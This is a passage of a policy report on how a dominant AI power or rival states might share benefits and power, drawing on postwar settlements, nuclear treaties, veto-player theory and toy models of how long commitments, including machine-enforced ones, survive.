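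A much stronger party could use any flexibility in a promise to escape it. If the leader decides what "fair" means, the weaker side has to rely on the leader's goodwill. An arbitrator would protect the weaker side better, but only if the leader couldn't replace or ignore her. So a flexible promise to share benefits would be reliable only if the leader also shared some power, at least over how to interpret the promise.

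### When sharing costs almost nothing

This may be too pessimistic about people. A leader who controlled most of the world's resources could make everyone else rich by giving away a small share of those resources, and might do so out of ordinary generosity, without any binding promise.

The logarithmic utility described earlier shows how little a leader could lose by sharing. If the leader has 10,000 units and another country has 1, a gift of 100 units lowers the leader's own utility from 4 to about 3.996 and raises the other country's from 0 to about 2. A leader who cared about the other country only 1% as much as about itself would want to give it about 1% of everything. If it cared that much about each of a hundred countries, it would give away half. Even weak goodwill could therefore produce large gifts, although one recipient's 1% is far less than the half it might have secured by bargaining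 while the race was close.

As with the bargain between rivals, the argument is weaker if the leader has ambitions that can use unlimited resources. For example, a ruler who wanted to fill the galaxy with monuments to himself might be unwilling to share even 1%.

The history of foreign aid is not very encouraging either. In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most never have. Britain reached the target in 2013 and wrote it into law in 2015, but the law only required ministers to explain any shortfall. When the pandemic strained its budget, the government cut aid to 0.5%. But a dominant power with automated factories might be hundreds of times richer than Britain, and its rulers might not have to choose between foreign aid and their own hospitals.

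A generous ruler is also much more likely to share benefits than power. He can give away 1% of his resources and still do almost everything he wants, whereas giving the recipients a veto might let them stop him from doing what he cares about most. People could therefore live very comfortably under him and have no way to object if he, or whoever came after him, decided to stop sharing.

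## Postwar settlements and rules imposed by a leading power

Victors in major wars have sometimes given weaker countries a say in the order that followed, although nobody could have forced them to. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that they did so out of self-interest. He studies what this report calls a *hegemonic settlement*, an order that a leading power sets up after winning a war and in which weaker states accept its lead on stated terms.

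### Why a victor might accept limits

A country that has just won a major war can dominate other countries, abandon them, or build an order that they will support. Ikenberry thinks the third option is often best for the country itself. To get that support, it has to convince the others that it will neither exploit nor abandon them. It can do so by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power, such as alliances that make decisions jointly. He compares this to a constitution, which helps the losers of an election accept the result by preventing the winners from using their victory to stay in office forever.

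The victor benefits because it spends less on forcing others to obey, and because the order may last after its own power has declined. Suppose it could take 80 units a year from other countries by force, but would spend 20 of them on policing. It would keep 60 a year while its lead lasted and get 20 a year after that. If it accepts limits instead, it gets 45 a year, and it still gets 45 after its lead has gone, because the institutions keep working. If the lead lasts 20 years, domination brings in 1,600 units over 40 years and restraint brings in 1,800. (The numbers are invented, and they count every year equally.)

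With these numbers, the victor should prefer domination if it expects its lead to last more than 25 years. If robots cut the cost of policing from 20 units to 1, the threshold falls to about 17 years. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would expect its lead to last indefinitely, so it would have neither of Ikenberry's reasons to hold back.

Restraint is also better for the victor than domination only if the institutions keep working after the victor declines. If they collapsed as soon as its lead ended, restraint would yield 1,300 units, which is less than domination would yield.

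### 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry expects a victor to bind itself most thoroughly when it is far ahead and when the states involved are democracies. A large lead gives the victor more to offer and makes weaker states more eager for protection. Democracies make more believable partners because they debate policy in public and foreign governments have more chances to influence them.

Britain was the leading power after the defeat of Napoleon in 1815. The great powers agreed to consult each other, but a proposal for a general guarantee of security failed. Ikenberry argues that it failed because most of the governments involved could not make binding commitments. Russian policy, for example, depended on the personal and rather eccentric views of Tsar Alexander I.

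In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, and Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations. European leaders feared that the United States would either dominate them or leave, and they wanted a firm American commitment to their security. The US Senate rejected the peace treaty, and the United States never joined the League. Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach, and he blames Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and conflicts among the allies. He may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if its failed predictions can be blamed on individuals, especially with only three cases.

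The theory fits 1945 best. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. It tried to tie other countries to these institutions while keeping as much freedom of action as possible for itself, but Ikenberry argues that it accepted some real limits. Relations among these countries remained stable after the Soviet Union collapsed, although many people expected the alliance to break up then.

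### Whether the limits bind the leader

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised the book but doubted that institutions can restrain a dominant state. Realists like Schweller explain relations between countries mainly by their power and interests. He argued that if a strong state controls an institution, the institution can bind only weaker members, and if the strong state doesn't control it, the institution can't bind that state. On this view, America's allies stayed because they did not expect it to attack or exploit them, and NATO's rules played little part.

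Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the argument in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters. Jervis agreed that an institution can't stop a great power that has decided to break the rules. But he thought that, years before such a decision, institutions affect what a government wants and is able to do. For example, Germany has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Nau thought the members' shared democratic values explained more than the institutions did.

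Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, tests Ikenberry's claims about NATO against the historical record. He accepts that the alliance made the United States less likely to abandon Europe but finds that it did little to limit what the United States could do. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–62, American officials consulted Britain and France but were prepared to act without them.

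The allies did sometimes get their way. In 1950, for example, they resisted American pressure to rearm West Germany quickly, and the United States had to change course. Trachtenberg argues that this happened because the United States needed European support against the Soviet Union, not because of NATO's rules. If he is right, a dominant AI power would be much less restrained than the United States was, because it would have no comparable rival and might not need allies.

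Glaser (2019) makes a different criticism, that the idea of a liberal order covers relations among its members but largely leaves out relations with everyone else. Even if the United States bound itself perfectly to its allies, that would not protect China.

### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) ranges from the International Cotton Advisory Committee to the UN's main climate treaty. The United States had already left the UN Human Rights Council and was in the process of leaving the World Health Organization. In September it left a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News'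 *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

None of these bodies could make the United States stay. A president could also make the decision alone, which counts against Ikenberry's view that democracies make more durable commitments. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) points out, however, that the practical effect is hard to measure, partly because the administration had already stopped working with some of the bodies. The list also leaves out NATO, the IMF, the World Bank and the UN itself, which matter most to Ikenberry's argument.

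The United States has used its position in NATO to change the terms of membership. Its allies largely accepted Trump's demands that they spend more on defence, according to AP's *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026). The Pentagon has also considered withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe. Congress had set a minimum of 76,000, but that minimum applied only to money for a budget year that ended on 30 September, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026).

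Some members of Congress want a stronger limit. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, describes a bill under which any presidential move to leave NATO would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A 2023 law already forbids a president to leave without Senate consent or an act of Congress. Both measures depend on other Americans, rather than NATO, to restrain the president.

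In 2002 Schweller suggested settling the argument by checking whether countries break the rules of institutions more often as American power declines. If they do, the institutions never had much effect of their own; if they break them less often, Jervis is right. The withdrawals favour Schweller only weakly, because people disagree about how far American power has declined, and a country might leave institutions because it feels strong enough to manage without them. The allies' behaviour fits Ikenberry better, since most of them paid more instead of looking for another arrangement.

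### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. The offer began with a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking. The group proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. No country would be allowed its own uranium plant, so inspectors would not have to guess whether one was peaceful. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants on their own territory.

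President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN in June 1946. Baruch added severe punishments for violations and insisted that no country could veto them. This would have been a large change, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. Acheson thought the addition was pointless, since nobody could punish a great power without a war, whatever the treaty said about vetoes.

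The order of steps mattered at least as much. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its remaining secrets. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

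Each proposal asked the other side to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's sequence, the Americans could have learned where Soviet mines and factories were and then found a reason to keep their bombs, while under Gromyko's, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb in secret after the Americans had destroyed theirs. The Americans would also have kept their knowledge of how to make bombs, so even after the last step they could have rebuilt their arsenal faster than anyone else could build their first.

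In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and by 1948 the commission had reported a deadlock. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The terms of the Baruch Plan would eventually have bound the United States as tightly as any other country, but at the start only the United States could have enforced them. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already building a bomb and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms.

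In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They found that people can come to support radical plans when a technology is very dangerous, but that this support may be weak or cynical. Some people back a plan because they expect the other side to reject it and take the blame. A government that proposed international control of AI might have the same motive, so its rivals would want to see it give something up early on.

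Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that secrecy can do harm. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. Many scientists expected about five, and it took four. A government that overestimates its lead has less reason to compromise, and the leader in AI might make the same mistake if its rivals hide their progress.

Experts mattered too, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, but they needed political skill. Oppenheimer and his colleagues designed a fairly detailed plan, but Baruch changed it. A similar plan for AI would face a further difficulty because, while bombs and uranium plants are hard to hide, a country that gave up its data centres could keep copies of its best models on a few drives.

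### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two decades later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty that mostly restricted other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material.

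In return, the five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The disarmament promise has no deadline and no inspectors. If the agency finds that a country has cheated, it can report the case to the Security Council, where each of the five has a veto. Each of them can also block any amendment to the treaty.

Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

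The treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. This gave countries without the bomb some power. In 1995 they could have renewed the treaty for another fixed period and made later renewals depend on progress towards disarmament, as some of them wanted. Instead the members extended it indefinitely, without a vote. The five accepted a programme of further steps, including a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it.

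Countries without the bomb therefore gave up a recurring chance to bargain in return for promises that nobody could enforce. They can still threaten to leave, but leaving would free their neighbours to build bombs too. An AI treaty with unequal duties would give weaker countries more influence if they had to renew it every ten years to keep it in force. Such a treaty would also be more fragile, and a leader that had become dominant by the renewal date might not care whether they signed again.

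The treaty has done better at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than at removing them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and the two largest nuclear powers made separate agreements with each other.

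It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was voluntary. Jervis credits NATO with helping to keep Germany from wanting the bomb, but Trachtenberg writes that West Germany was made to accept non-nuclear status in 1963. This is his main example of Europeans giving way because they feared what the United States might otherwise do.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed a bargain of this kind for AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear, perhaps temporary, lead in powerful AI by developing it quickly and denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and took the same deal. Amodei hoped this might lead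 to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the lead.

In the terms used earlier, this deal would be benefit-sharing without power-sharing. Countries that took it would give up the chance to become rivals. The coalition would promise them benefits, but Amodei did not describe any institution through which they could hold it to that promise. The coalition would enforce the deal with its own military power and could withdraw the benefits at any time. A country could leave if it was willing to lose them.

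Ikenberry's theory suggests that such an offer would attract more countries if the coalition also bound itself. He thinks the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit Soviet weakness. An adversary that saw no such limits on the coalition might prefer to fight or sabotage it before its lead became decisive.

Amodei has since put more weight on restraint. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still opposed selling advanced chips to China and wanted democracies to use AI for defence, but he also wanted firm limits on what they could do to their own citizens. By November he had delayed his company's next model and was calling for a law that would slow every frontier company in the United States.

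These aims conflict to some extent, because a coalition that slows down loses part of its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two-month delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's proposed law would use up a third of that lead. The coalition could delay that long once, but probably not every year.

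### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think no country should try to win the AI race. They have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet, and suggest starting with smaller steps.

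The treaty would ban any new training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that some well-known models of 2025 had exceeded. Runs using between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models.

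The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. Governments would therefore have to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers as well as count chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

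If a country broke the rules, the coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, but the draft's main text doesn't mention air strikes.

Franklin Roosevelt had a similar idea for keeping the peace after the Second World War. According to Trachtenberg, he told the Soviet foreign minister in 1942 that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and possibly China should act as the world's policemen. Every other country, including France, would disarm, and the policemen would blockade and then bomb any country that threatened the peace. The policemen would have kept the weapons they denied to others. The AI treaty is fairer in this respect, because its limits on training and research would also apply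 to the United States and China.

Control of the treaty would be much less equal. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that ran it. They could add other members, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who has the power to make such a treaty work.

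The council could probably enforce the treaty against a small country, but its threats would be less convincing against a nuclear-armed country that refused to join. Only the United States could enforce it against China, and vice versa, through sabotage, war or a return to the race. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders who feared a secret project elsewhere might consider cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

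Most other countries would gain little by leaving the agreement. The AI coalition would act against dangerous projects even in countries that had never signed, so a country that left would still face the same limits. North Korea, by contrast, became free to build a bomb, at least in law, when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the AI limits once researchers have succeeded for years in making AI systems safe and the world is better protected against misuse. Unless the council had expanded by then, Washington and Beijing would decide when those conditions had been met.

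## Which path leaves less room for revision

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would not necessarily be harder to change than a single victor's rules. Two governments would decide when to lift the treaty's limits on AI, whereas a victor would decide alone. But either signatory could wreck the treaty by itself, and a victor could hand its rules to an AI system that nobody can overrule.

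### One rule under four arrangements

Suppose that in 2040 someone bans sending settlers beyond the solar system, and by 2080 many people think the ban was a mistake.

A dominant government that made the rule without binding itself can drop it quickly and without anyone's consent. No foreign power can press it to do so, although the officers, engineers or voters it still depends on might. The arrangement could also end through a coup, a disputed succession or a failure of the AI systems that keep the government in power.

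If the government instead gave the rule to an AI enforcer it can't overrule, the rulers of 2080 are as bound by it as their subjects. The rule can change only if the founders provided a way to change it, and only with the consent of whoever they named. They might have named an assembly, all adult citizens, or nobody. Protesters can't achieve much by pressuring rulers who have nothing to concede. The rule could still fail if someone hacked the enforcer, if its training was flawed, or if its interpretation of the rule drifted.

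Under an ordinary treaty among three great powers, all three must agree before the terms can change, but any of them can leave, cheat or start a war. Each is under constant pressure from the other two, and one that badly wants to settle other stars may get its way by threatening to leave. If the treaty ends, each power can do as it likes, which all three may have signed it to avoid.

If the three powers build a machine to enforce their treaty, a power can no longer get its way by threatening to leave. A power that wants a change has to persuade the other two or offer them something in return, and the machine has to accept what they agree on. The treaty could still break down if the machine malfunctions, if one power captures it, or if one power becomes too strong for it to control.

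A country outside these powers has no formal say in any of the four cases. Its prospects are probably best under the ordinary treaty, because the three governments may compete for its support.

### Counting vetoes

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines a *veto player* as anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change. In Greece parliament alone can change a law, whereas in the United States the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree. He argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move further apart.

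For example, suppose a treaty caps the power of AI systems at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each party prefers caps closer to its ideal. A party whose ideal is 60 would accept any new cap between 50 and 70. A party whose ideal is 80 would accept anything above 50, so the two can agree on any cap between 50 and 70.

If a third party joins and its ideal is 70, nothing changes, because it would accept every cap that the other two would. If its ideal is 52, it would accept only caps between 50 and 54, so the room for agreement shrinks from 20 points to 4. If its ideal is 40, it wants a lower cap, and the three can't agree on any change.

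Tsebelis describes the party at 70 as "absorbed", because its veto blocks nothing that the other parties' vetoes don't already block. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how hard a treaty is to amend. Twenty governments with similar aims may amend a treaty more easily than two with different aims.

Parties can also agree to give up their vetoes. For years any one member of what became the European Union could in practice block a shared law. The Single European Act of 1987 let a large enough majority outvote the rest, and according to Tsebelis the members then introduced hundreds of laws and completed their single market within five years.

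The United Nations Charter is much harder to change. Two-thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment, and then two-thirds of all members must ratify it, which means at least 129 of the 193. These must include all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block an amendment. Members have amended the Charter only three times, and the last amendment took effect in 1973.

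A veto holder can change its mind, though. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15, France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and the United States and Britain abstained. All the permanent members had ratified the change by the end of August 1965, probably in part to win the goodwill of newly independent countries in Africa and Asia, but none has ever agreed to give up its veto.

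Tsebelis warns that when a political system can't produce change, people may replace the government or the whole regime, or judges and officials may start making the rules themselves. Something similar has happened at the UN, where practice has departed from the Charter's text without an amendment. The Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members of the Security Council, but Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991. The Charter also seems to require all five permanent members to vote for any important decision, but the council has long let decisions pass when one of them abstains.

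A machine that enforced the Charter literally would have blocked these adjustments. A more flexible one would have had to judge which departures from the text its makers would have accepted.

### A toy model of one century

The following model uses invented numbers to compare the four arrangements. In each decade, a lone leader has a 30% chance of wanting to change the original terms, and it always changes them when it wants to. Each party to a three-party treaty also has a 30% chance of wanting a change, but the terms change only if all three want it. If their wishes are independent, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. An ordinary treaty also has a 40% chance of breaking down each decade, compared with 1% for a machine-enforced treaty.

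The leader's terms have a 70% chance of surviving any one decade, so their chance of surviving a century is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. The ordinary treaty's chance of surviving a decade is 0.973 × 0.6, or about 58%, and its chance of surviving a century is 0.5%. The enforced treaty's chance is 0.973 × 0.99, or about 96%, for a decade and 69% for a century.

| Arrangement | Chance that the terms end or change in a decade | Chance that they survive a century |
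|---|---|---|
| Unbound leader | 30% | 3% |
| Ordinary treaty, independent wishes | 42% | 0.5% |
| Enforced treaty, independent wishes | 4% | 69% |
| Enforced treaty, wishes that coincide half the time | 17% | 15% |
| Enforced treaty, identical wishes | 31% | 3% |
| Leader bound by an enforcer that allows no amendment | 1% | 90% |

Very little of the original terms survives under either the unbound leader or the ordinary treaty. This is because the leader changes its mind and, of the ordinary treaties that end, about 24 in 25 break down. Under the enforced treaty, nearly three-quarters of the changes come by agreement.

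How easily the parties can revise an enforced treaty depends heavily on whether they think alike. If all three always want the same thing, their treaty is as easy to revise as a lone leader's rule. They might agree because a scientific discovery changed everyone's mind, or because all three governments took advice from similar AI systems. If they relied on similar AI systems, they could easily revise a bad treaty, but they could also all make the same mistake at once.

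Self-binding raises the leader's figure from 3% to 90%. The figure for the enforced treaty is lower, at 69%, because its three parties can still amend it together. The leader's figure would also fall to 69% if it let three independent bodies amend its rules. In this model, then, a single power can leave less room for revision than rivals can, or the same amount.

Nobody knows whether an enforcer's chance of failing would be near 1% per decade. If it were 10%, the enforced treaty would have only a 27% chance of surviving a century.

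### What happened to past settlements

The model assumes that ordinary agreements often break down and that enforcement makes them last. The history of wars provides some evidence for both.

The political scientist Harrison Wagner suggested that negotiated settlements of civil wars are fragile because both sides keep the ability to fight, whereas a victory destroys the loser's organisation. *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (Licklider, 1995) tested this on 91 civil wars. Negotiated settlements did break down more often than victories, but only in wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious ones. In these wars, genocide was more likely after a victory than after a settlement. Some victories may have lasted because the winners killed or drove out the people who would have objected.

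Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) studied civil wars since 1940 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year on average. War returned after 12% of victories (10 of 81), 22% of negotiated settlements (5 of 23) and 31% of ceasefires (4 of 13). It returned after 6% of rebel victories and 17% of government victories. After adjusting for how deadly a war was and whether it concerned identity or territory, Toft estimates that victory made a new war about 24 percentage points less likely.

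These numbers are small. If two of the five failed settlements had held, the rate for negotiated settlements would have been 13%, about the same as for victories. The wars that ended in negotiation had also lasted longer, 173 months on average against 66, so they may have been harder to end by any method. On the other hand, about two-thirds of the negotiated settlements came in the 1990s and so had less time to fail.

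Senese and Quackenbush (2003) argued that settlements of disputes between states last longer when one side imposes them. Usually only the loser wants to reopen imposed terms, so only the winner has to deter the other side, whereas after a compromise each side may have to deter the other. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, examined the peace that followed 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. Imposed settlements were again the most stable. Whether a dispute ended in victory or stalemate made no significant difference, so winning apparently made peace more stable only when the winner also imposed the terms.

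Outside enforcement seems to help negotiated settlements. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that civil war negotiations between 1940 and 1990 always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed if none did. *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* repeated an earlier analysis with different data and a stricter test of when a war had ended. Third-party guarantors remained a strong predictor of stability, but regional autonomy mattered much less than in the earlier analysis.

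*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020), a study of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001, found that peace lasted longer when outsiders had applied military pressure. Ceasefires that followed diplomatic pressure were more likely to break down, and economic pressure had no long-run effect. Outsiders choose which wars to get involved in, which could skew the comparison, but the results held when Pechenkina compared similar ceasefires with and without pressure.

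All of these studies measure whether fighting resumed, not whether the terms stayed the same. Terms can change without renewed fighting, as when a victorious government rewrites its constitution or two governments amend a peace treaty. *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, an American research project, has collected and coded the agreements, exchanges and speeches behind interstate settlements since 1816, and this data might help researchers study the terms themselves.

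Treaty withdrawals are more relevant evidence. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals since 1945 from more than 5,000 multilateral treaties. That is less than one withdrawal for every three treaties, even though many have dozens of members that could leave.

Treaties between great powers about their most important weapons have done worse. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after 31. Russia suspended New START after 12. An earlier treaty, START I, expired after its full 15-year term. That is three breakdowns in a combined 88 years, or roughly a 29% chance of breakdown per decade. If the toy model used 29% instead of 40%, its ordinary treaty would survive a century between 2% and 3% of the time, about as often as the unbound leader's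 terms. Four treaties are far too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that 40% is not absurd.

### Why AI could be different

The third parties that guaranteed peace in civil wars were usually much stronger than the people fighting. The United States and China have no such guarantor. A machine might serve as one, but none of the studies includes a settlement that a machine enforced.

Past victors also faced dangers that a future one might not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because foreign armies destroyed it, and that the Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. New technology upset other arrangements, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A world government would have no foreign armies to fear, and inventions might become rare once people had made most of the possible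 discoveries. Past upheaval is therefore weak evidence that no future arrangement could last.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is unpredictable until it settles into a slot. But if AI speeds up invention, the world might first change faster, and treaties and rulers might fail sooner than history suggests. Any settlement would then be most at risk in its first few years, before its makers had secured it.

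### What could remove the pressure to change

Like Bostrom, MacAskill thinks a hegemon or world government would be under less pressure to change because it would have no competitors. The example set by other countries can create as much of this pressure as their armies do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's claim that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

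Treaties between rivals, even machine-enforced ones, would still let countries compare the results of different policies on matters the treaties left open. If one country let its citizens edit their own memories and another banned it, each could see how the other's choice turned out. But if a treaty fixed a single policy everywhere, nobody could observe the alternative.

Rivals' positions could also become fixed without any promises between them. If defending territory became permanently much easier than attacking it, which MacAskill calls *defence-dominance*, each power could keep what it had forever. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways past them. Once technology reached its limit, attackers might have no new methods left to find.

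MacAskill suggests that whoever first claims a star system may be able to hold it indefinitely. If star systems went to whoever reached them first, the most powerful groups at the time would get nearly everything, and an auction would favour the richest. This division could come soon after an intelligence explosion, since he estimates that reaching every star system in the galaxy would take perhaps only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. Owners could still trade or give away stars, and each could change the laws in its own territory, but people with no stars could not force anyone to share. Whether star systems will be that easy to defend is very uncertain. If they are, a multipolar world might leave plenty of room to revise the laws within each territory but almost none to revise how territory is divided.

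A government could also extend its power step by step. MacAskill imagines world leaders who can secure their position for only ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such steps cover 1,270 years. If each step has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all seven succeed is about 70%. A government that had to renew its hold every ten years, with the same chance each time, would need 127 successes to last that long, and its chance would be well under 1%.

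Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the same process. At the start, the leaders don't have to commit all the resources that permanence requires, have all the technology, or decide exactly what they want to make permanent. A group of allies could also begin with a few minimal rules and gradually add more, until changing course had become very unlikely without anyone ever having chosen that. The argument is weak where it assumes that each longer step is as likely to succeed as the last, since a plan for the next 640 years has to allow for many more surprises than a plan for ten.

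### A ruler who changes his mind

A good reply in defense of the lone ruler is that he can think things over, admit a mistake and give up power without anyone's permission. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might do this, so a dictatorship doesn't settle the future by itself. Reformers also have to persuade only him, whereas under a treaty they might persuade two governments and fail with the third.

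Something like it happened in Bhutan. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck gave up much of his power in 1998, ordered work on a written constitution, and abdicated in 2006, before the first elections to the national assembly. Many of his subjects said they preferred royal rule. But in the early 1990s his government had driven out tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking residents, who got no say in the new system.

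MacAskill doubts that a world dictator would reflect very much. Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views, and a dictator never has to hear an objection. People who fight their way to power are also more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. And if a ruler can design the people and machines around him to approve of him, he may see no reason to doubt himself.

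A more basic difficulty is that an unbound ruler can also choose to end his own freedom. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. For example, if there is a 10% chance each decade that some ruler installs an enforcer nobody can remove, the chance of this happening within a century is about 65%. If three independent treaty partners each had a 10% chance each decade of wanting a permanent joint enforcer, the chance of their building one within a century would be only about 1%. However, their treaty might well collapse first, and the race that followed could produce a lone ruler.

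### Expiry dates, renegotiation and voiding rules

People who want the benefits of a commitment without making it permanent can limit how long it lasts. Forethought suggests that a first deal between great powers might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end. This would help governments that don't yet fully understand the AI advice they are getting. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. When the 30 years were up, they tightened their commitment by signing a ban on mining, which they can lift before 2048 only if every voting member agrees.

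Antarctica hasn't made any of those countries dominant, but AI might. In the earlier example of two countries that split resources evenly, if one country's chance of winning the race had risen to 95% by the renewal date, it would insist on at least 63% of the resources for the next period. The trailing country would then have lost much of the protection it signed for.

An expiry date can also start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. If a treaty ends in 2060, each side has reason to begin building up in 2058 so that it can bargain from strength. Each expects this of the other and so begins in 2056 instead, and the treaty may collapse well before it expires. One possible remedy is a rolling term, in which the parties meet every year and extend the treaty so that it always has 20 years left. A party that refuses to extend it gives the others 20 years of warning, but they may take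 the refusal to mean that the race has begun.

If the enforcer of a dominant power's commitment switches itself off in 2090, whoever controls the government then is free to revise everything, even if they seized power. The population gets a say only if the founders arranged for an assembly or a vote to decide what comes next, and provided some means of making the rulers comply with the decision.

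Voiding rules cancel a commitment when something was wrong with it from the start. Courts release people from contracts they signed under threat or by serious mistake, though poor judgement alone is rarely enough. Forethought suggests that deals about the far future could allow broader grounds for cancellation. The parties might agree to let a future AI model decide whether their deal had been badly conceived.

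That model would have to separate bad judgement from bad luck. A country that agreed to an even split and then won the race will say that it was foolish to sign, but the split may have been sensible when nobody knew who would win. If the model cancels deals too readily, they no longer insure anybody. If the winner trains the model or controls what it reads, the model may cancel whatever the winner dislikes. Forethought also notes that voluntary voiding rules won't protect the people most likely to make terrible bargains, since those people may not think to ask for such rules.

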